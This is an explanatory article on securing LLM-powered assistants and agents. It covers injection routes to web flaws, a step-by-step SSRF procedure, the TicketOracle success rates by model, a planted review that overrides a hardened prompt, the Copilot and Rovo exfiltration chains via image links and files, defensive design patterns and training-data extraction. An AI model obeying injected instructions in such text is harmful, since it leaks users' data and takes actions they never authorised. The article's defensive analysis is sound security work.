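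Human approval limits excessive autonomy, and it works best when the actions are few and easy to understand. The CNCF article reserves it for high-impact steps such as production releases, deletions and data exports. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reviewer may miss data hidden in non-printing characters. A shop employee approving a refund would do better to see the order record, the amount and the customer's original words than only the assistant's summary, which the attacker's text may have shaped.

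OWASP (2026) moved excessive agency from sixth place in 2025 to third in its list of language-model risks. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said expert judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly on this risk. He isn't neutral, because Zenity sells protection for AI agents and backs the OWASP project, but this edition was the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data.

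### Ordinary weak points behind the model

The developers meant to give the assistant access to refunds, but model output can also reach parts of an application where text has effects they never intended. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) trace routes from an attacker's text, through a model, to eight long-known kinds of web flaw. They found documented examples for five and constructed the other three by analogy. The table lists the five documented kinds and server-side request forgery, a constructed one that they later tested.

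| Where model output goes | What goes wrong | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The model writes a query that reads or changes data the user has no right to | Read-only account, limits on tables and commands |
| Web page | The browser runs code contained in the reply | Encoding or cleaning the reply before display |
| Page template on the server | The template engine evaluates the reply as code | Passing the reply in as plain data |
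| Operating-system command | Extra text in an argument runs as a second command | Running commands without a shell, checking arguments |
| Record lookup | The service returns a record without checking who owns it | Checking ownership on every lookup |
| Internal web request | The server fetches an address the attacker chose | Building addresses in code, blocking internal ones |

The lookup case closely resembles the shop's assistant. In an incident made public in November 2025, a public chatbot took order numbers from customers' messages and passed them to a lookup function that didn't check whether the person asking owned the order. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern and the service didn't limit the rate of requests, so a stranger could request one order after another and get other customers' email addresses and delivery details. Some of the requests were ordinary sentences,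 and the stranger didn't need to override any of the model's instructions because the model had no way to determine whose order it was.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection only if the developer fixes the command's structure. When a model writes the whole query, it also supplies the structure, so an attacker can ask in plain English for the contents of the users table. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend using a read-only database account, limiting queries to a list of permitted tables, and running a program that parses each query and rejects destructive ones.

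In the command case, the security company Snyk found that a tool server for managing Amazon's cloud would run a second command if someone added it to the first. Developers usually run such servers on their own machines, where outsiders can't contact them directly. But an attacker can reach the server through a developer's AI assistant by putting instructions in a code repository. If the assistant reads them, it may add the extra command to its next call. The command then runs with the server's privileges and whatever cloud credentials it holds.

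### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a web request to somewhere the server can reach and the attacker can't. With a tool-using assistant, it works like this:

1. The attacker picks an internal address, such as an administration page that accepts connections only from programs on the same machine.
2. The attacker gets that address into text the model reads, either by typing it into the chat or by planting it in a stored review or ticket.
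3. The model writes a call to the application's web-fetching tool, with the internal address in place of the usual one.
4. The application sends the request from inside its own network, and the internal service answers because it trusts its neighbours.
5. The application adds the answer to the context, and the model repeats it to the attacker.

The last step is unnecessary if the request itself does the damage. For example, a request to an address that deletes a user account is harmful even if no one sees the reply.

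Internal addresses matter particularly in the cloud because some of them issue credentials. Cloud machines can usually contact a metadata service, an internal address where a program can request details of the machine and a token for its service identity. The program doesn't need a password because running on the machine is enough to authorize the request. An attacker who gets the application to make that request may obtain the token and can then use that identity's permissions from elsewhere.

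*Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how much access such a token can give. The researchers deployed an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform with a tool that queried the metadata service. The service returned credentials for a Google-managed service account, whose default permissions let them read everything in the customer project's storage buckets. They could also download restricted container images belonging to Google. The token's scopes, which limit the APIs it can call, also covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the account lacked the further permissions needed to open anything there.

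The researchers wrote the hostile tool themselves, so the experiment shows what the credentials could do but not how often an injection could obtain them. A tool that accepts only an address would often fail to get them. Google's metadata service, for example, rejects requests without a particular header, which such a tool can't add, though a tool that runs code or lets the model set headers can. Google has since changed the deployment process and documented the accounts involved. It advises customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs.

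### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a small concert-ticket website, TicketOracle, to measure how readily different models would carry out a request forgery. The site's assistant has one tool, which fetches any address the model supplies. An administration service on the same machine can list, create and delete users, and it requires no login because only local programs can connect to it. The attacker can use the public chat and post event reviews. They know that the assistant can fetch addresses, and they guess the names of common administration pages.

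They tried four direct attacks through the chat:

- **Port probing** uses the assistant's replies to learn whether a service is listening at an internal address.
- **Data leak** fetches the list of users, with their phone numbers and addresses.
- **State change** fetches an address that deletes a user or an event.
- **Blind request** does the same, but the page returns nothing, so the experimenters confirmed success from a server log.

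In the fifth scenario, the attacker plants instructions in a review, and an innocent user later asks what people think of the concert. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran all five scenarios with an ordinary system prompt, then with a hardened one that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The table gives successes out of ten in April 2026.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Planted review, ordinary prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
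|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack on every model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attribute this to the list of permitted addresses, which caught bad ones before the model's reasoning could act on them. But the list was part of the prompt, so the defence relied on the model to follow it. An attack on Llama 3.3 exploited this weakness with a planted review that said the list now included the internal address, and it worked ten times out of ten.

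The planted-review attack on Llama succeeded six times before the prompt was hardened and ten times after, but the researchers had also added text to the review to defeat the hardened prompt. That stronger attack may account for the whole increase, so the comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that hardening made the attack more effective.

GPT-oss never disclosed the user list in a direct attack, but it carried out the state-changing request every time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview rejected port probes but also carried out every state-changing request. These refusals seem to depend more on how suspicious a request looks, or how private the data is, than on whether the person asking has the authority to make it. An application can't use such refusals as access control.

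The zero success rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging but weak evidence. Even ten independent trials with no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. These trials weren't independent, because all ten took place in one conversation and the model could read its earlier refusals before each new attempt. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words. The experimenters also didn't optimise their attacks against particular models, and adaptive attacks have raised success rates sharply elsewhere.

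### Whether the model creates the flaw

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually carries an attack to an existing flaw rather than creating one. The examples largely support this. In the order-number chatbot, an ownership check would have stopped the leak whatever the model did. In TicketOracle, blocking internal addresses in the fetching tool would have reduced every result in the table to zero. A login on the administration service would have protected the user records, but it would not have stopped the port probes. Developers already know how to add these protections, and acting on this conclusion would focus their effort on code they can verify.

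The experiment can't establish the claim, though, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian put the flaw in TicketOracle on purpose. Their choice of cases also nearly guarantees the answer. They define their subject as attacks that reach traditional weak points in web applications, so every case includes one.

The missing login on TicketOracle's administration service existed before any attack, but outsiders couldn't reach the service until the developers added the fetching tool for the assistant. The flaw therefore came from the AI feature, though not from the model itself. A company that asks whether adding an assistant will make its application less safe should count such a tool as part of the assistant.

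The shop's refund is a harder case for the claim. Suppose a customer persuades the assistant that undamaged goods arrived broken. The order service then checks the token, confirms that the customer owns order 4417 and pays the right amount to the original card. No query, page or command has gone wrong, and a security tester would find nothing to fix in the order service. The weakness is the decision to let a model judge whether a refund is due, which a member of staff did before the assistant existed.

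The claim therefore holds well for the routes in the earlier table but poorly for actions that depend on the model's judgement. Real attacks can combine the two. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how researchers used injected text in a public GitHub issue to gain editing rights over a Google Cloud project. They also needed a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools in the software that ran Google's coding agent. Correcting either would probably have stopped the attack, but the injected text could reach these flaws only because an agent read the issue.

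### One edit permission on Google's agent platform

An attacker can also take over an AI feature without deceiving its model. *Rogue Agent* (July 2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes such a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots and voice assistants. Developers can add Code Blocks, Python code that runs during a conversation, for instance to check user input. Google runs this code in a container it manages, and all the agents in a customer's project that used Code Blocks shared one container.

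The file that prepared and ran each Code Block was writable. A Varonis researcher used a Code Block on one agent to replace that file with an altered copy, which then ran for every agent in the project that used Code Blocks. The altered copy could read whole conversations, send them to an outside server and make an agent display any message, such as a request to enter a password again. An attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the console looked normal while the altered copy kept running. Google's logs recorded neither the replaced file nor the code inside it.

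All this required only one permission, the right to update playbooks (the instructions for a conversation) on one agent. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that permission let its holder run code. An administrator could easily mistake it for a right to edit content. The "patch" permission in the Kubernetes role for restarting Deployments grants the same kind of power, though its name doesn't make that obvious.

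Only a malicious employee or someone in control of a developer's account could have used the flaw, and neither Varonis nor Google knows of any real attack. Varonis reported the problem in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June.

Varonis presents the case as evidence that AI chatbots widen the attack surface. The flaw is an ordinary isolation failure that could occur in any service that runs several programs' code in one writable container. But the chatbot made it worth exploiting, because private conversations passed through the container and customers were used to answering the bot's questions. A company using the service could also do little to protect itself. The container had open internet access and sat outside the perimeter that Google sells to keep data from leaving a project, so even setting up that perimeter correctly did not prevent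 the exposure.

### Lowering the model's privileges

Defences that stay outside the model can work even after an injection succeeds. David C recommends a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant that reads email from strangers should then have no tools that the company would refuse to a stranger. If several people wrote parts of the context, a strict reading leaves the assistant only the rights that all of them share:

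assistant's rights = rights of author 1 ∩ rights of author 2 ∩ …

Suppose the customer in the current conversation may view order 4417, but the person who wrote an old ticket may not. Under this rule, the assistant should lose the right to look up the order once retrieval adds that ticket. The shop therefore couldn't use old tickets and order lookups in the same context. The assistant also couldn't issue a refund after reading a customer's message, because no customer may issue one.

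Refunds could still be automatic if the assistant only filed a request, as a customer could through a form. Conventional code would then approve small claims that meet fixed conditions and send the rest to staff. The shop would lose the model's flexible judgement on refunds, but attackers would try to exploit that judgement.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a similar principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can guarantee this, so they describe six ways to build agents for narrower jobs. The table applies them to the shop.

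| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What an attacker could still do | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Prompt a listed action at the wrong time | Answers that interpret the result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any ticket | Change the content those calls carry | Changing course after a surprising result |
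| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each old ticket and returns only yes or no | Get a wrong answer about their own ticket | Details that don't fit the fixed answers |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools and handles tickets by label, while another reads them and has no tools | Falsify the text behind a label | Plans that depend on what the ticket contains |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes tickets to models without tools | Alter data as it moves through the program | Steps that the program didn't foresee |
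| Context-minimisation | The chat service turns the message into a query, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply | Influence the query | Replies fitted to the customer's wording |

In the dual pattern, the model with tools can request an email to the address stored under a label, but it never receives the address itself. Conventional software inserts the address only when it makes the call. Instructions hidden in the stored text therefore can't reach the model that chooses the tools. The email may still go to the wrong person if the model that read the ticket extracted an address the attacker had put there.

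One of the ten case studies in *Design Patterns* is a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose action selection and context minimisation for it. They assume that the chatbot retrieves only internal documents, so they treat the customer's own message as the main danger. The shop's assistant, however, retrieves old tickets that customers wrote. It would need a further pattern for those, such as a model without tools that reduces each ticket to a product code and a type of fault from a fixed list. *Design Patterns* recommends combining patterns because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

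### CaMeL

The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text when the program calls it. Text in an email or ticket therefore can't add a step to the program.

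Even when the program is fixed, an attacker can still change the values that pass through it. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, and its interpreter checks these records against security policies before each tool call. If the shop's staff asked such a system to refund a damaged order, the program might look up the order, find the payment account and send the money. A policy could require the account to come from the order database. If a ticket supplied a different account number, the model that read the ticket might accept it, but the interpreter would block the payment because the number came from a ticket.

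Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents perform tasks such as handling email, making bank payments and booking travel while reading text that may contain injections. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Many companies would accept that drop in completed tasks for agents that handle payments or private records.

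Some of the loss comes from the design itself. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planner can't know which tools to include because it has to write the program without seeing the email. Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that asks the user to confirm too many calls brings back the problem of tired reviewers. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the agent's reports are true. A dishonest review can still produce a misleading summary, because summarising it was a legitimate step in the program.

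*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent seems to need to look at each screen before choosing its next click, so the planner wrote out a complete set of branches before it saw anything untrusted, with instructions for each screen that might appear. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. An attacker who controlled part of the screen couldn't add a new action, but could change what the agent saw and so steer it down a branch written for a different situation.

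## Data theft through an assistant's context and outgoing links

Injected text can do damage even if an assistant has no power to pay, delete or change anything. When the assistant can read private data and write a reply, an attacker may be able to steal the data through the reply itself. Many chat pages accept replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, and turn them into web pages. In the shop, a theft could go like this:

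1. An attacker files a ticket about a common complaint, such as a late parcel. The ticket also contains instructions to end the reply with an image and to put the customer's details in the image's web address.
2. Another customer asks about a late parcel. The chat service retrieves the attacker's ticket and looks up the customer's order, so the context now contains both.
3. The model follows the instructions. Its reply includes an image address on the attacker's server, with the customer's name and home address at the end.
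4. The customer's browser loads the image automatically. To do this, it sends the full address to the attacker's server, which records it.

The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the customer sees an ordinary answer. An address of 2,000 characters has room for about 300 words, and a reply can contain several images. A network policy on the assistant's pod wouldn't prevent the theft, because the request comes from the customer's browser, outside the cluster.

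### Three conditions and Meta's rule

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together make this theft possible:

- The assistant can read private data.
- It reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It has an exit channel.

The shop's assistant meets all three conditions, though its developers may never have considered them together. The order lookup gives it private data, old tickets expose it to strangers' text, and the chat page loads images, which can send data out. Willison is most worried about users who connect tools from different suppliers to one assistant, since no supplier controls the combination. A single tool can also meet all three. GitHub's official tool server for AI assistants could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also open pull requests (proposed code changes), through which the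 private code could leak.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, or can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

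The main difference from Willison's version is "change state", which covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed this addition because his own three conditions cover only data theft. Meta's diagram marked an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state as safe if it has no private data, but Willison soon objected that this combination can still cause harm. If an agent reads public comments and edits a public website, for example, an attacker could use it to deface the site.

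### Whether removing one condition is enough

To steal data through an assistant, an attacker has to get instructions in, find something worth stealing and get it out. In principle, removing any one of these conditions prevents data theft. Meta gives the example of an imaginary email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to act against its user. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to real private data, or can't write to untrusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. In practice, each condition is hard to remove completely.

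Checking who sent a message doesn't establish who wrote the text in it, because a trusted sender may forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. For an agent that writes code inside a company, Meta suggests a stricter filter based on who wrote each piece of data the agent reads. That would work better, but few companies have records of who wrote their old tickets and shared documents.

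Private data is also difficult to exclude. In Meta's example, a research assistant uses a browser with no logged-in accounts, so it can't open the user's mail. But the user's request is still in the context, and a question about a rare illness or a planned merger may be the most sensitive thing an attacker could learn. Meta accepts this exposure and advises telling users how the assistant might share their data.

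Exit channels are probably the hardest to list, because some don't involve an outside address. Willison describes an attack on Atlassian's tool server in which an outsider files a support ticket containing instructions. When an employee asks an AI tool to process the ticket, the tool copies internal data into it, where the outsider can read it. A firewall would detect only a routine ticket update. Meta's wording covers this case well, because writing to a ticket changes state even if a developer wouldn't think of it as external communication.

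The rule covers only one session at a time, which leaves another gap. Suppose an assistant reads strangers' mail in the morning and saves notes, with no access to private files. In the afternoon, a new session treats the notes as trusted, reads private files and sends messages. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, but the notes can carry an attacker's instructions from the first to the second. The rule works here only if the notes stay labeled as untrusted. Stored text has already played a part in a real flaw. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that Varonis found in Copilot, used malicious links and persistent "memory poisoning".

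### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their work email, chats and files. It meets two of Willison's conditions by design, because it reads private data and also reads emails that anyone can send to an employee. Its protection against data theft therefore depends on recognising injected text and controlling how data can leave.

Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs got past both in January 2025 with an attack they called EchoLeak. They reported it to Microsoft that month and published it in June, after Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The attacker only had to send an email. CyberInsider describes a chain that combined prompt injection, ways around Copilot's safeguards and unusual Markdown formatting to get data out of the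 context. Aim called the general problem "LLM scope violation", meaning that someone manipulates a model into leaking information from beyond its intended context.

The same team, now called Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim, published three more attacks on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), Cato's own report, describes them as zero-click chains that turn emails into data theft. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do still have to use Copilot. The email sits unread until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieves the email while looking for an answer. An attacker who can't predict the question can write an email that touches on many common topics.

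Copilot then collects confidential information that the employee is allowed to read, and the three chains differ in how it leaves:

- **Image address.** Copilot puts the data in the address of an image in its reply. The browser loads the image through Microsoft's Bing service, and Bing passes the data on when it requests the image from the attacker's server.
- **Saved file.** Copilot creates a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with the data in its address, and saves it to the company's online storage. Microsoft's background software later processes the file and fetches the link.
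- **Code.** Copilot runs Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no network access. The researchers broke that isolation, and the code sent the data directly to an outside server.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that, in tests of the saved-file chain, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. A monitor that watched only the conversation would have missed the theft. The session in Meta's rule therefore has to include what other software later does with the files an agent leaves behind.

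Microsoft's filters for this kind of injection failed to block any of the three chains. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not carry out direct commands, but the researchers could get it to follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. One would expect this weakness in a filter that judges text by its wording.

Varonis published SearchLeak in June 2026, after EchoLeak and before ReLeak. The attack required one click on a link whose address contained instructions for Copilot's search page. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists login codes, email messages and meeting details among the data at risk. Microsoft classes the vulnerability as command injection and rates its severity 6.5 out of 10, according to the official entry reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

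| Attack | How the instructions arrived | How the data left | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Markdown in the reply | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link that the user clicked | Image request through Bing | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Unread email | Request from the code sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved file | Unread email | Link fetched by background software | 11 November 2026 |
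| ReLeak, image address | Unread email | Image request through Bing | 15 November 2026 |

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the ReLeak dates. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the code flaw and about 12 to 16 weeks for each of the others. Microsoft rated the code flaw "critical", with a score of 8.6. The fixes are on Microsoft's servers, and customers don't need to do anything, according to its advisory.

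Cato says it knows of no affected customers or real attacks, but this is only partly reassuring because a theft would have been hard for anyone outside Microsoft to notice. In all three chains, Microsoft's systems sent the final request to the attacker's server, so a customer's network logs would at most have recorded a browser contacting Bing.

### Fixing exits one at a time

Willison lists more than a dozen products with the same kind of flaw between 2023 and 2025, and says that their makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data had taken. Blocking the route works however persuasive the injected text is, whereas Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security.

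ReLeak shows the limits of this approach. Copilot had gained the ability to create files and run code, and each gave attackers another way to get data out. The Bing route is even stronger evidence. Antipov notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by June, yet Cato again got data out of Copilot's replies through Bing images that summer, this time without a click.

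Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI, so it benefits from that conclusion, although Microsoft's patches confirm that the flaws were real. The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of whether Copilot has become less safe, because a more thorough search will find more flaws in the same product. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

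The recurrence does support the narrower conclusion that a company can't rely on a list of known exits when its assistant keeps gaining features. Images, stored files and running code involve different parts of Microsoft's systems, and any software that fetches an address can become an exit once a model can write that address. It would be safer to deny outside requests by default from anything that handles model output, then allow particular destinations as needed. Microsoft had promised a similar restriction for the code sandbox, guaranteeing in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave. The sandbox didn't meet that guarantee, so even a sound default needs testing.

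### A web-search setting that left the web open

Atlassian's assistant Rovo works across the company's products, including Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for storing shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an indirect injection that made Rovo send Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an attacker. Rovo sent the data through a tool that retrieves web addresses, and no one had to approve the request.

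Atlassian lets an organisation turn off web search in Rovo, but PromptArmor's attack worked even with it off. The setting controls whether users can add public websites to Rovo's sources. It doesn't stop Rovo from contacting outside websites, as an administrator might reasonably assume, because a separate tool opens specific addresses. That tool matters more for data theft, since the attacker needs a request to reach a server they control, whether or not Rovo can find anything there.

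The Hacker News (2026) disputes PromptArmor's description of the attack as zero-click, because the victim has to expose Rovo to the poisoned content and then make a normal request. The narrower claim that the theft needs no separate approval is better supported. PromptArmor attributes the flaw to Rovo not checking whether the agent had constructed the address itself. Rovo also displays Markdown images from model output, which could give attackers a second way to steal data, but PromptArmor didn't demonstrate a complete attack using them.

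Varonis found a different route into Rovo, called RovoBlast, which Atlassian has fixed. A crafted link placed instructions in the victim's chat, and Rovo's browsing agent then sent company data to the public web. When asked what it could read, Rovo listed Atlassian's products, Slack, Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, databases and uploaded files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. Atlassian offers connectors to more than 50 platforms. Each connector adds to the data an attacker could steal through the assistant, and many also bring in text written by outsiders.

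### Files a user could open but would never have found

An assistant can also reveal private data with no attacker involved. Suppose the shop gives its staff an assistant that searches company files. An employee asks how the company decides bonuses, and the answer quotes a spreadsheet of everyone's salaries that a manager saved years ago in a folder open to all staff. The employee always had permission to open the file but didn't know it existed.

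The salary file had stayed private because it was hard to find, and the assistant removed that protection. The access controls worked as the manager had set them, nobody injected anything, and the data went no further than the employee's screen. Ordinary company search can also expose such files, but usually only to someone looking for them, while an assistant can bring one up in answer to a question about something else.

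The two problems need different fixes. The salary file is exposed by its folder's permissions, so blocking images and outside links would not protect it. Even with those permissions corrected, ReLeak could still be used to steal files that the employee needs for work. But excessive permissions make an injection worse, because the attacker can try to steal anything the user can open. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advised administrators to reassess who has access to what.

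That review is slow in a company with years of shared folders. A quicker option is to let the assistant search only a few approved collections, such as current policies and product manuals. But the assistant then can't answer many of the questions that made it attractive, because the useful detail is often in an old email or a forgotten report.

### Permission checks at retrieval

An assistant usually searches an index, a copy of the company's documents arranged for quick lookup. The program that builds the index often has the right to read everything. If the chat service searches the index without checking who is asking, any employee can get text from any file. The basic rule for each question is therefore

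passages in the context = passages that match the question ∩ passages the user may open.

Whether the service filters by permission before or after the search affects how well this works. Suppose the index holds 10,000 documents and an employee may open 200 of them. If the service picks the five best matches and then removes the forbidden ones, it will keep an average of 5 × 200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 documents, assuming permissions are unrelated to relevance. The employee will usually get no answer, even if one of the 200 documents contains a good one. Filtering before the search solves this, but the index then has to store permissions alongside the text and keep them current. If it updates them once a night, someone who loses access in the morning can keep reading the documents through the assistant until that night's update.

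These checks are essential, but they don't stop attacks like EchoLeak and ReLeak. The employee is allowed to read both the confidential file and the attacker's email, which is in their own inbox, so both pass the check and end up in the same context. Stopping the attack at this stage would mean limiting the assistant to the rights shared by everyone who wrote part of its context. It then couldn't use the company's price list to help an employee answer a new client's email.

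### Keeping customers' data apart

A company that serves many customers can give each one a separate index, or put everything in one index and label each record with its owner. A shared index is cheaper to run, but a query that doesn't filter by owner can search every customer's data. With separate indexes, a missing filter is less likely to expose another customer's records.

Separation would limit the assistant to the current customer's own tickets, so it would have no other customer's details to reveal. An attacker's ticket would also never enter anyone else's conversation, which would prevent the theft described at the start of this section. However, the assistant could no longer learn from other people's tickets that a certain lamp often arrives with a cracked base. Staff could add that knowledge by writing a help page about common faults, but this would take them time.

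Keeping each company's Copilot data separate is necessary, but it doesn't stop attacks that arrive through channels meant to be open to outsiders. ReLeak worked within a single company's data, and the attacker's email got in the normal way because inboxes accept mail from strangers. A staff assistant that reads every customer's tickets has the same problem.

### Limits on outgoing addresses

The most direct way to limit where data can be sent is a list of permitted sites. A web page can give the browser such a list, called a content security policy, and the browser then refuses to load images from anywhere else. The email assistant Superhuman AI had a policy that allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can save data included in an image request. Willison (2026) explains that a prompt injection in an email used this to submit the contents of dozens of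 sensitive messages to an attacker's form. Superhuman has since fixed this. ReLeak similarly used Bing, a trusted service, to pass data to an untrusted one.

A list of permitted sites therefore works only if none of them stores or forwards data for strangers, and large sites with many functions rarely meet that standard. The list is much safer if it contains exact page addresses and the application rejects any address with text added to it.

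Meta suggests a different limit for a travel assistant. The assistant may open only addresses from trusted sources, and none that it constructed itself. The ban on constructed addresses, which PromptArmor found missing in Rovo, stops an agent from adding stolen text to the end of an address. The restriction to trusted sources is just as important, because an attacker who supplies N ready-made addresses can learn up to log₂ N bits from which one the agent opens. With 1,000 links on a hostile page, one request could reveal three digits of a secret, and two could reveal a six-digit login code.

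Limits like these hamper some assistants much more than others. Many travel sites put the city and dates in the address of a results page, so an assistant that can't construct addresses can't check hotel availability unless someone builds a dedicated tool for it. Asking the user to approve each unfamiliar address lets the assistant keep constructing them, but the user may not recognise stolen data, because it can look like the long strings of characters in ordinary web addresses.

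The shop could limit its customer assistant much more tightly. The chat page could remove all images from model output, and conventional code in the chat service could turn an order number or help page name into a link, after checking that the order or page exists and that the customer may open it. Customers would lose pictures in replies and links to outside sites such as the courier's, unless the developers added those to the code as well.

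## Data leakage that needs no injected instruction

An AI feature can leak data even if nobody has planted an instruction in what the model reads. The shop's assistant puts customers' text in places where the shop never kept it before, some of which belong to other companies. The table sorts leaks by where the data was held.

| Where the data sat | How it gets out | What limits the leak |
|---|---|---|
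| Model weights | The model repeats text from its training | Keeping private records out of training data |
| Hidden context | A reply repeats the system prompt or a retrieved passage | Keeping secrets out of the context |
| Shared cache | Response times reveal what another customer sent | A separate cache for each customer |
| Stored embeddings | An attacker rebuilds text from lists of numbers | Protecting the numbers as carefully as the text |
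| Prompt logs | Someone reads stored requests | Storing fewer requests, for less time |
| The provider's live systems | An intruder copies requests as they arrive | Sending less, to fewer companies |

Restricting the links and images in replies, which helps against theft by injected instructions, does little about any of these.

### Memorised text in model weights

Training adjusts a model's weights, which are numbers, so that it predicts the next token more accurately. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the best prediction is its exact text. Storing text in the weights this way is called memorisation, and getting the model to output it is called extraction.

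Carlini, Liu and colleagues measured memorisation in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They added sentences containing random numbers to a model's training data, then checked how likely the model found the true number compared with all the others it could have been. They defined

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value).

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the true code first, its exposure is 13.3 bits. If the model ranks it 5,000th, about the average for a random ordering, the exposure is 1 bit.

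In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues extracted real training data from OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated hundreds of thousands of passages, picked 1,800 that looked most likely to be memorised, and found that 604 matched the training data. One gave a person's name, email address and phone number. The one-in-three rate doesn't measure how often GPT-2 repeats training data in ordinary use, because the group checked only the passages they had picked.

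More recent measurements have found much longer passages. For *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the chance that they would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Because the probabilities of the 50 tokens are multiplied together, a 50% chance requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (the geometric mean).

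Chat products have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks, but these don't reliably prevent the extraction of training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce 76.8% of the same book almost word for word, and Grok 3 to reproduce 70.3%, without jailbreaking either model. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%. All four are now older models.

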